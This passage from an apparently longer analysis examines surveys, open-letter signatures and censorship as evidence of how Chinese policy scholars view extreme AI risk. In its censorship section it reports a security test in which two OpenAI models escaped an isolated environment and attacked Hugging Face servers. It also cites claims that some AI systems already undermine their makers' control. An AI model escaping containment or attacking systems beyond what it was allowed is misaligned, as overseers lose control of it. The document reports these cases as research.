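Corvino and Li's two remaining questions asked students to rank the most likely causes of human extinction and the AI risks that concerned them most. Misaligned AI came last among the causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Among AI risks, existential risk came third in the overall scores, behind surveillance and misinformation but ahead of political tension, wealth inequality and bias.

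These results are compatible because a rank depends on what else is on the list. Suppose a student rates their worry about extinction through AI at 5 out of 10. If they rate the other causes of extinction from 6 for natural disaster to 9 for nuclear war, AI comes last. If they rate surveillance at 7, misinformation at 6, and the other AI risks besides extinction at 4 or less, the same score of 5 puts existential risk third on the list of AI risks.

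Rankings also don't show how worried people are. If the student halved every score, neither order would change, so a university of very worried students could produce the same rankings as a university of calm ones.

The two questions also measure different things. One was about which causes of extinction were most *likely*, and the other was about which AI risks were most *concerning*, which is closer to priority. Neither shows how probable respondents thought any risk was. A student who puts nuclear war at 20 percent and AI at 10 percent ranks them in the same order as one who puts them at two in a million and one in a million.

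Corvino and Li point out that American adults also ranked AI last when the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked them an almost identical question in 2023. The students' ranking is therefore poor evidence that people in China are unusually relaxed about extinction from AI.

The method of counting makes a difference too. Existential risk was second, not third, when Corvino and Li counted only first choices. Ten imaginary students ranking three concerns can show how this happens:

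| Number of students | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Surveillance | Misinformation | Existential risk |
| 3 | Existential risk | Surveillance | Misinformation |
| 2 | Misinformation | Surveillance | Existential risk |

Existential risk has three first choices and misinformation has two. But if a first choice counts for three points, a second for two and a third for one, surveillance gets 25 points, misinformation 19 and existential risk 16. A danger that a few people rank first and most others rank near the bottom will place higher by first choices than by points. The real students may have split in a similar way, with a minority very worried about existential risk and many others hardly worried.

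### Why 17 percent and 68 percent can both be right

Only 17 percent of the students agreed that AI could threaten the human race, compared with the 68 percent in Zeng and Sun's survey who said that strong AI poses an existential risk. The surveys differed in their respondents, dates and questions. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, so a respondent could say yes while believing that nobody would ever build it. Corvino and Li asked how worried students were that machines with AI could eventually pose a threat. A student who thought superintelligence would be deadly but impossible had no reason to worry, and a third of the students doubted that AI would ever surpass human intelligence.

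These two numbers are not evidence of a rise or fall in Chinese concern between 2021 and 2024. The gap between them is large, but the wording changed too much to attribute it to time.

Comparisons with the United States raise the same problem. Corvino and Li conclude that elite Chinese students worry less about existential risk than people in Europe and the United States do. They compare their 17 percent with a 2023 YouGov poll, in which 17 percent of American adults thought extinction through AI "very likely" and 27 percent "somewhat likely". But YouGov asked about likelihood, while Corvino and Li asked about worry. YouGov also polled a cross-section of adults rather than students at two elite universities, and did so a year earlier.

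Support for a pause was similar in both Chinese surveys, at about 33 percent in the 2023 poll by Zeng's centre and 35 percent among the students. Opposition was 31 percent in the earlier poll and 43 percent among the students, but some of this apparent increase may come from a difference in the answer options. Zeng's centre offered "would not be effective" as a separate answer, and nearly 30 percent chose it. The students had no such option, so those who thought a pause was desirable but unworkable had to disagree or stay neutral.

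Translation can also change a question. Corvino and Li could not find a natural Chinese equivalent for "transformative AI", so they used 前沿人工智能 ("frontier AI"). They also misread an earlier Chinese result, writing that around 90 percent of Zeng and Sun's respondents expected strong AI only after 2120. That figure includes everyone who picked any date, and "after 2120" was just the last option. The most popular date was 2050. Zeng and Sun's summary is confusingly worded, so the mistake is understandable, but it makes Chinese respondents seem far more sceptical about strong AI than they were.

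Corvino and Li acknowledge that students might have given acceptable answers instead of honest ones. The survey was anonymous, but students had to submit WeChat IDs to be paid. The questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States were the most political, and the majority answers to both matched the government's position. This does not prove that students hid their views, because between 55 and 82 percent of Americans also supported regulation in the polls that Corvino and Li cite, depending on the wording. It would help to know how many students would support government regulation of other things, such as video games or private tutoring.

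These students resemble policy scholars in some respects. They attend the universities that house CISS, I-AIIG and the School of International Studies, and some will advise the government. But they studied all subjects, and most had probably never had to assess AI risks for an official. The survey gives a partial picture, from April 2024, of the population that future scholars will come from.

### Public polls on loss of control

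In early March 2024, a poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, found that 63 percent of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, it wasn't clear what "loss of control" meant in the poll. Respondents could have understood the phrase in several ways, and the word "might" made the statement easy to agree with.

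The Paper's poll provides almost no evidence about policy scholars' views. More than two thirds of its respondents were under 35, so they were unrepresentative even of the public, and the poll did not ask them to weigh AI's dangers against its benefits. Concordia, which wrote the overview, judged that Chinese polls on AI remained "of limited quality" and that those on frontier safety were not at all representative.

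A later survey used a more careful sample and a more specific description of the danger. For the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), the Tsinghua centre questioned 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025. It used census data to set the proportions of men and women, age groups, regions, and urban and rural residents. Respondents rated how threatening 17 security challenges were to China, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). These are some of the average scores:

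| Security challenge | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| US–China strategic competition | 3.60 | 1 |
| Taiwan Strait situation | 3.23 | 4 |
| Use of AI in the nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 7 |
| Uncontrolled AGI and super AI becoming a reality | 2.86 | 13 |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 16 |
| Terrorist activities | 2.63 | 17 |

About 29 percent of respondents rated the threat from uncontrolled AGI and super AI as high or very high, and about 37 percent rated it as low or very low. The exact shares are uncertain because the published percentages for each challenge add up to about 102.6 percent, which is more than rounding can explain.

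The public rated uncontrolled AGI above nuclear war, whereas the students thought nuclear war more likely than AI to cause extinction. This may be another effect of wording, since the public rated threats to *China* rather than causes of extinction. A respondent could also have given nuclear war a low score because it seemed unlikely, not because it would do little harm. Similarly, a respondent may have given uncontrolled AGI a low score because the technology seemed far off, or because the government seemed able to control it.

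Misuse scored higher than loss of control. A third of respondents saw AI in nuclear, chemical and biological applications as a serious threat, a concern the AGI item does not capture. The item on these applications is vague, since it could cover anything from a terrorist designing a virus to an army putting AI in charge of its missiles.

The earlier surveys in the series can't show whether concern about AGI has grown. The list of threats in *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2023), which was based on a November 2022 survey, had no item on AI. The centre's April 2024 survey for *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2024) asked about military uses of AI and the risks of civilian AI, but not about AGI. The centre would have to repeat the 2025 question to measure any change.

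The changes to the questionnaire are weak evidence of how CISS staff view AI risk. CISS is one of the main centers for Chinese policy scholars working on AI, and by 2025 its staff considered uncontrolled AGI worth listing alongside Taiwan and nuclear war. They may have thought it a serious danger, or only wanted to know whether the public did.

The respondents are ordinary citizens. Scholars' answers can't be separated from the rest, because the survey puts teachers in the same occupational category as doctors, lawyers, journalists and sports professionals.

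### Chinese researchers in international surveys

International surveys of AI researchers include people working in China, so they could in principle offer a better view of expert opinion. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in what they think is the largest survey of its kind. They took names from preprints on AI and related subjects and emailed a random selection of 99,516 authors in June and July 2024. Of the 3,765 respondents who named the country they worked in, about 300 (8 percent) said China.

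The paper gives no separate results for those 300. It reports that respondents from China and India made up 60 percent of those from low- and middle-income countries, but does not compare their answers with anyone else's. The questionnaire was available only in English, and everyone on the mailing list had published in English, so the 300 are more international than Chinese AI researchers as a whole.

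The survey's best-known result also depends heavily on question format. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers by hand. Existential risk was mentioned by 3.4 percent, compared with 10.6 percent for malicious use and 8.8 percent for misinformation. Because the question asked for one worry, a researcher who feared extinction slightly less than misinformation would not appear in the 3.4 percent. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. In the paper, alignment and control is a separate category with 4 percent of the answers.

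Other surveys have found much more concern by asking directly. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, discussed in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the researchers gave at least a 5 percent probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many of the questions seemed to assume an existential threat.

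The two results are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about misinformation. But respondents to the direct question must give a number even if they have never thought about the subject, and respondents to the open question can name only one worry. A survey of Chinese policy scholars would need both kinds of question, because using only one could make their concern look high or low depending on which was chosen.

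The same survey respondents can look worried or unworried about AI risk depending on which of their answers a reader picks. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI specialists and received 111 responses. Some 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The sample is too small to show much about any one country.

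Most people in these surveys are computer scientists or engineers, so a separate result for China would still leave out policy scholars. A researcher could reach them by collecting authors' names from CNKI articles on AI governance, much as O'Donovan and colleagues did from preprints, and writing to all of them in Chinese. The main difficulty would be getting enough replies. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Their 4,260 usable responses amount to 4.3 percent of the people they invited. At that rate, a survey of 1,200 policy scholars would yield about 50 usable responses, fewer than the number of humanities and social science scholars who answered Zeng and Sun's survey in 2021.

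## What do signatures on open letters and joint statements show?

People who sign an open letter attach their names and jobs to a particular claim, whereas survey respondents are usually anonymous. Between March 2023 and April 2026, at least 29 people with posts in mainland China signed one or more of ten international texts about the dangers of advanced AI. Only four are clearly policy scholars, and most of the others are computer scientists or technology executives.

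### What the signatories endorsed

The first of the ten letters and statements was the pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023. Zeng Yi's centre polled people in China about it. MIRI reports that Zeng signed the letter, so he was not neutral on the question his centre polled.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May 2023 and is one sentence long. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At least five people with posts in China signed it:

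- Zeng Yi
- Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu and then dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua
- Zhan Xianyuan, also of Tsinghua
- Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute
- Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of the electronics company HTC

The sentence is about priority, so a signature on it implies no particular estimate of how likely extinction is.

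Five of the ten texts come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four.

| Meeting | Main claim or demand | Signatories based in China | Policy scholars among them |
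|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Countries must act together to stop uncontrolled frontier AI from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity" | 4 | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Ban AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power or deceive its makers, or that helps people build weapons of mass destruction | 13 | Xue Lan, Fu Ying |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good", and countries need emergency plans | 12 | Xue Lan, Fu Ying |
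| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some current AI systems can already undermine their makers' control, and tend to | 15 | Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Gao Qiqi |
| London, April 2026 | Countries should work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | At least 2 | None confirmed |

The Venice signatories also warned that misuse or loss of control could be catastrophic for all humanity, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024).

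"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, warns of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". A 2024 announcement by Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》*, names Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan among the paper's co-authors. Gao Qiqi, a political scientist now at Fudan University, is also one.

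The Global Call for AI Red Lines, one of two campaigns in autumn 2025 that asked governments to act, urged them to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". Its *Individual Signatories* list includes Liang Zheng, vice dean of Tsinghua's I-AIIG, along with Huang Tiejun, Zhan Xianyuan, Tang Jie of the AI company Zhipu, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI.

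The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* goes further, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and until the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed it since 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names Yao and an AI executive, Peng Zhang, as signatories. Peng Zhang is probably Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names Zhang Ya-Qin.

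The London signatories made the unusually specific prediction that non-state actors with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities "within the next year". They mentioned loss of control only briefly, as one of the broader risks ahead, and gave no date for it. The statement could therefore serve as evidence of when they expect serious misuse, but not of when they expect loss of control.

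The London text also differs between languages. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the English original and the official Chinese translation. In English, the signatories write that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake. The Chinese version puts the figures at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. A researcher coding the severity of expected harm from the Chinese text would record a death toll about ten times higher.

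### Ten lists, 29 people

The Chinese names on the ten lists add up to 64 signatures. The next table shows everyone who signed at least two texts, plus Liang Zheng. The totals are minimums, because the open campaigns' long lists may include more Chinese names.

| Person | Dialogue statements | Other texts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy scholars** | | | |
| Xue Lan, Tsinghua | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | *Science* paper | 4 |
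| Fu Ying, Tsinghua | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | – | 3 |
| Gao Qiqi, Fudan | Shanghai | *Science* paper | 2 |
| Liang Zheng, Tsinghua | – | Red Lines | 1 |
| **Scientists, executives and others** | | | |
| Zhang Ya-Qin, Tsinghua | All five | Extinction, *Science* paper, superintelligence | 8 |
| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua | All five | *Science* paper, superintelligence | 7 |
| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Pause, extinction | 5 |
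| Zhang HongJiang, BAAI | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | – | 3 |
| Huang Tiejun, BAAI | Beijing | Red Lines | 2 |
| Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI | Beijing, Venice | – | 2 |
| Yang Yaodong, Peking University | Beijing, Venice | – | 2 |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Venice | Red Lines | 2 |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | Beijing | Superintelligence (probably) | 2 |
| Tian Tian, RealAI | Beijing, Shanghai | – | 2 |
| He Tianxing, Tsinghua | Venice, Shanghai | – | 2 |
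| Lu Chaochao, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice, Shanghai | – | 2 |
| Brian Tse, Concordia AI | Shanghai | Red Lines | 2 |
| Zhan Xianyuan, Tsinghua | – | Extinction, Red Lines | 2 |

The other 11 people signed one text each. Zhang Ya-Qin and Yao account for 15 of the 64 signatures, nearly a quarter. The four policy scholars account for ten. Nine of those are on dialogue statements or the *Science* paper, which only invited participants or co-authors could sign. Liang is the only one of the four confirmed to have signed an open campaign.

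Three of the four also work at Tsinghua. Xue and Liang are at I-AIIG, and Fu Ying heads CISS. None of the 29 works at the state think tanks CASS, CICIR or the DRC.

The number of policy scholars depends on who counts as one. Zeng Yi directs a centre for AI ethics, and Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai, work at CAICT. Including all three would raise the total from four to seven. Including Hong Kong would add Bryan Druzin, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who signed the Red Lines call. But MIRI describes Xue Lan as a "prominent scientist", and accepting that label would remove one of the most important names from the list.

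Names and lists also need checking by hand. Tang Jie of Zhipu appears elsewhere as Jie Tang, founder of Z.ai, the company's newer name. One version of the organisers' list, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, marks Zhang Ya-Qin as a Venice signatory, but another, IDAIS, omits Zhang. In July 2025 Concordia AI reported that top Chinese figures had signed a "Shanghai Consensus" on AI safety. This is probably the Shanghai dialogue's statement under another name, so counting both would count the same signatures twice.

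The rise from four Chinese signatories in Oxford to 15 in Shanghai is weak evidence of growing concern, because the later meetings were larger and location clearly affected who signed. People based in China made up about half of the signatories in Beijing and Shanghai, but about a fifth in Oxford and three eighths in Venice.

### The same names in Washington and Paris

*Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) describes a panel on the dangers of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill on 29 April 2026. Two Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined by video. The two American-side speakers were Max Tegmark, who had signed the Oxford statement with Zeng and the Shanghai statement with Xue, and David Krueger, who had signed the Red Lines call. Because most of these speakers had already signed statements together, the event adds little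 new evidence that Chinese and Western experts agree.

MIRI quotes one remark from each Chinese speaker. Zeng said that nobody has "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to rule out catastrophe. Xue said that international agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be. Only Zeng's remark is about the danger itself. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could still agree with Xue's.

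Both also have leading roles in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. The association debuted at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) lists Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng as notable people who helped build it. Fu does not appear on the association's website but announced its launch in a newspaper article. Together the four account for 19 of the 64 signatures.

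CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, and it lists an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues found that its main function was to represent China in international discussions. They saw few signs that it would test AI models at home, as the British institute does. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, though the exact relationship was unclear. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, but to them the experts themselves seem genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk.

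For these four people, signing international statements is now almost part of the job. But that can't explain their earlier signatures, which came before CnAISDA existed. Zeng signed the extinction statement in May 2023, Yao signed in Oxford that October, and Xue and Fu signed in Beijing in March 2024. It is more likely that their international contacts helped them create CnAISDA than that CnAISDA led them to sign.

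### What a signature means

Groups usually negotiate joint statements. At the London meeting, the scientists and governance experts drafted the text together over three days before signing it, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Each signatory accepted the final wording, but some may have wanted a stronger or weaker warning.

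The Oxford statement's signatories called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records. Several Chinese experts whom Concordia quoted in 2024 proposed only 10 to 20 percent of staff or funding for safety. A signatory who preferred 15 percent might still have signed because they supported the rest of the statement.

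People can also sign the same text for different reasons. Singer and colleagues report that Xue led the drafting of a July 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later Xue signed the Venice statement, which has that phrase at its centre. Dong, of CISS, regards the phrase as a Chinese challenge to Western dominance of the subject. One person could have signed the statement mainly because it warns of catastrophe, and another mainly because it adopts a diplomatic position that China favours.

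Even the short statement on superintelligence means different things to different signatories. Its organisers call it a prohibition, but *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Russell, a signatory, as saying it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Yao might read the statement either way.

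Signatories don't necessarily speak for their employers. The lists give people's posts to identify them, and the Red Lines campaign has a separate page for individuals. In July 2025, Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, and Hu Naying, who works there, endorsed the claim that some AI systems already tend to undermine human control. Four months later, CAICT ranked AGI escaping human control as a medium-to-low priority. The two positions are compatible, since a model can deceive its testers today and still be far from able to escape them. But an analyst who took the two signatures as CAICT's view would have expected a higher ranking.

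Contributing to a research plan is an even weaker commitment. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing the risk of losing control. A contributor presumably thinks the subject deserves research, but may expect the research to find that the risk is small.

### Why a missing name reveals little

Most policy scholars probably never had the chance to sign a dialogue statement. None of the first four statements has more than about 32 signatories from all countries combined. The organisers and their partners also influence who attends. Five of the 15 Chinese signatories in Shanghai worked at the two Chinese institutions that helped host the meeting: the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

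Not everyone who attended these meetings signed the statements. More than 20 experts met in Oxford, and Tsinghua AIR reports that only some of them signed. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai dialogue as director of the laboratory that co-hosted it, but is not among the signatories. Zhou has argued that safety and capability should rise together, so indifference to safety probably doesn't explain the missing signature.

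Zeng Yi signed all three earlier dialogue statements but isn't on the Shanghai list either. This absence is weak evidence that Zeng had become less worried. In late 2025, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University issued a joint statement to launch AIR Net (2025), a research network on AI governance, and the following April Zeng warned Sanders's audience about superintelligence.

Many Chinese policy scholars who have written about extreme risks are also not among the 29, including Yang Qingfeng, Tang Shiqi, Pang Xun and Xiao Qian. Xiao, a deputy director of CISS, argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI". Analysts who relied on signatures to identify worried scholars would have missed all four.

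Some scholars may fear an AI catastrophe but disagree with the remedy a statement proposes. The Beijing signatories compared AI to nuclear weapons, recalling how scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" in the Cold War. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai think this comparison leads governments to the wrong controls. A scholar who agreed with them could expect AI to cause a disaster and still refuse to sign. Huang Tiejun has endorsed red lines but also argued for improving defences rather than slowing development, which fits the Red Lines call much better than the call to prohibit superintelligence.

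Other scholars may not sign because they want to avoid foreign campaigns. Signatories of the superintelligence statement include Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. A professor at a Chinese state university could agree with the statement and still not want to appear beside them.

The organisers could make missing names more informative by publishing how many Chinese policy scholars they invited and how many declined. Three signatures from 40 invitations would suggest some kind of reluctance, while three from three would suggest that the lists are short because few scholars were invited.

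### Why signatures are still worth counting

Signatures are easier to verify than most other evidence about Chinese opinion, because anyone can check who signed, what the text was and when it appeared. By contrast, when Sheehan and Zhuang report that influential people expressed concern in private conversations, readers have to trust the two writers' account of who those people were and what they meant.

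Signing can also be risky, because a signatory's colleagues, employer and government can all see the signature and may hold it against them years later. Fu Ying and Xue Lan have long-standing ties to the government and much to lose by endorsing a text that officials find offensive. Their signatures on the Beijing statement are therefore strong evidence that a senior figure could publicly support red lines against existential risk in 2024.

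The risk of signing varies between people and texts, however. After the Beijing dialogue, the signatories presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. Signing may improve the standing of someone with that kind of access. A lecturer at a provincial university would get no such meeting and might have to explain the signature to a department head.

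The superintelligence statement was probably riskier to sign. It calls for prohibiting technology that major companies are trying to build, while Chinese leaders want AI to drive economic growth. Yao, who signed it, has expressed similar concerns in China. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The signature and the speech leave little doubt that Yao takes the risk of human extinction seriously. No policy scholar among the 29 has a confirmed signature on the superintelligence statement.

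## What can scholars not say in public, and how does that shape the record?

Chinese scholars can publish articles about AI causing human extinction, and several have. Criticising the Chinese state's use of AI to watch its citizens is much riskier. The published record is therefore more likely to omit some claims than others, and analysts need to know which claims are dangerous to make before they infer anything from a claim's absence.

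### How opinions drop out of the record

Censorship after publication is the easiest constraint to document, because somebody has usually seen the text before it is removed. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) describes the case of Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national online identity system would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account, and state media attacked the professor. Wang also reports that censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

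The writer Yaqi Li reports a similar experience. Li wrote an essay to introduce Chinese readers to the American backlash against AI, and an order then went out to remove it from Chinese platforms. Li doesn't say who gave the order or why. The essay was about opposition in another country, so the censors may have disliked the example of ordinary people organising against a technology the Chinese state promotes.

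That would fit a finding by the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who collected Chinese social media posts before censors could delete them. They reported in 2013 that censors tolerated much criticism of officials but removed posts likely to spur collective action. Their data come from 2011, before Xi Jinping took power, and Lao's case suggests that criticism alone can now be enough to draw censorship.

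Censorship also reaches private messages. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about Xi's remark on "immortality". The message appeared on the sender's computer but vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it. Scholars who know this may be guarded even in private chats.

Editors can stop an argument from appearing at all. Chinese rules require journals to get advance clearance for certain sensitive topics, including some writing on national defence, and an editor who isn't sure whether an article needs it can reject the article. People outside the journal can't count these rejections, though they can check the cuts to Amodei's essay against the English original.

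Scholars may also censor themselves. The New Republic's *Lessons from China’s Delicate Dance of Censorship and Expression* uses the China scholar Perry Link's phrase "fossilized fear" for the habit of censoring oneself before any official steps in. Some people keep quiet, while others say things they don't believe, which is called preference falsification. If ten worried scholars keep quiet, a count of published articles will include ten fewer that express concern, and if they write reassuring articles instead, it will also include ten more of those.

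In October 2025 the New York Times ran a report headlined *China punishes ‘excessively pessimistic’ social media users*. The risk of such punishment might well make a professor hesitate to post a forecast of human extinction.

Career incentives also influence what scholars say, but more subtly. Many Chinese universities give academics credit when a senior official comments on a report they have submitted, which gives them a reason to study problems that officials already want solved. The defence experts Bresnick studied have a similar reason not to criticise the army openly. But warning about AI risk can also help a career. In Logogram, Elmgren finds it plausible that some Chinese experts comment on AI safety largely to join "an ostensible global class of farsighted technical visionaries". Elmgren thinks this is more likely when a person's interest is recent and shallow.

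Funding can influence the questions scholars ask. Zhang Dongdong's *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* ("The Three Global Initiatives and a New Approach to Global AI Governance", 2024) organises global AI governance around three of China's diplomatic initiatives, on development, security and civilisation. Zhang, who teaches in a school of Marxism, had a Ministry of Education grant to study American strategic narratives about AI and how China should respond. An author using this framework could discuss extinction under security but would not have to.

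State money doesn't determine the conclusion, though. Su and Jia had support from the National Social Science Fund for their article against the nuclear comparison, and they wanted scholars to calm the public. To find out whether funding makes scholars calmer or more worried, a researcher would have to compare many funded and unfunded articles, and ideally rejected grant applications too.

Internal reports (*neican*, 内参) may contain franker opinions than published work. Scholars, journalists and officials write them for restricted circulation, and the political scientist Wen-Hsuan Tsai has described how a leader's written comment on one can prompt policy action. A scholar might privately warn officials that a Chinese AI project is dangerous but publish only an article about the general importance of safety. Another might tell officials that talk of extinction is exaggerated but sign an international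 statement about extinction risk. Outsiders can't tell which happens more often, so they don't know whether the public record makes scholars look more or less worried than they are.

### Which parts of the subject are sensitive

Catastrophic AI risk was discussed openly in China well before 2026. Yao Xu and Zhang Ao of Fudan (2024) wrote in *人工智能生存性风险* ("Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence"), published in a Chinese technical journal, that people consider human extinction a possible end point of AI's existential risks. In May 2024, the Tsinghua School of Public Policy and Management posted a Chinese translation of the *Science* paper on extreme risks a week after the English version came out. Wen Gao had already written about extinction in two party newspapers.

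A July 2026 article on the website of *Qiushi* (求是), the Communist Party's main theory journal, shows how much an author can say about loss of control. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Should Take the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?"), Zhong Yan (2026) describes a security test in which two OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The models had apparently guessed that the site held material about the test.

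Zhong quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely. Zhong also cites a sceptic, Yann LeCun, who thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with those who call the risk real and faults American policy for putting too little emphasis on safety. All the named experts are foreign, as is the company at fault.

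| Claim | Evidence of how freely people can make it |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI could threaten human survival | It has appeared in journals, party newspapers and *Qiushi* |
| AI takes jobs and helps fraudsters | Yaqiu Wang finds it tolerated, especially as a matter of responsible governance |
| American carelessness could lead to loss of control | *Qiushi*'s website published it |
| Unreliable military AI could start or escalate a war | Defence experts write about it, often in the form of advice |
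| China's AI policy is cutting the country off | Censors removed articles on the subject |
| The state uses AI to control citizens | The authorities deleted Lao's posts |

A warning about superintelligence is riskier to publish when it touches on the subjects in the last three rows. A scholar might think a catastrophe is most likely to come from a Chinese military system or from a national programme moving too fast. If the scholar publishes only the general warning, a coder will correctly record the concern about catastrophe but miss where the scholar thinks the danger lies.

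### Elmgren's rule

According to Elmgren, savvy people in China generally avoid expressing beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and a prominent person may repeat a message on instruction. But when an issue is within the bounds of acceptable discussion and the leadership has not settled on a view, experts have "considerable leeway", and Elmgren thinks their statements then give some indication of their real opinions.

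If the leadership has taken no position on whether superintelligence is dangerous, a professor who says it is and another who says it isn't are probably both sincere. If the leadership then declares that it is dangerous, agreeing becomes easy and reveals less about what a professor believes. Anyone who still publishes the opposite view is taking a risk, which makes the publication better evidence of sincere belief.

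The rule is sensible but hard to apply. Lao criticised the online identity system while it was still a proposal, and the authorities punished Lao anyway. Elmgren's condition about acceptable discussion covers this case, but outsiders learn what is acceptable largely by seeing who gets punished. Analysts may also infer from experts' published disagreements that policy is unsettled, but they can't then use the unsettled policy as proof that the disagreement is sincere.

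### What Xi and *Qiushi* said in 2026

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) said that AI must always remain under human control. Near the end, he called for better measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). Most of the speech concerned economic growth, open-source technology and help for developing countries, and he did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

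In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati says Xi's speech contains his first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI. He had used the idea in January, but at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. Arcesati isn't sure that Chinese leaders share the worries of Western safety researchers. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's top theory journal suggested a broader meaning of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement and power.

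Qing Yuan (2026) went further in a November *Qiushi* article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

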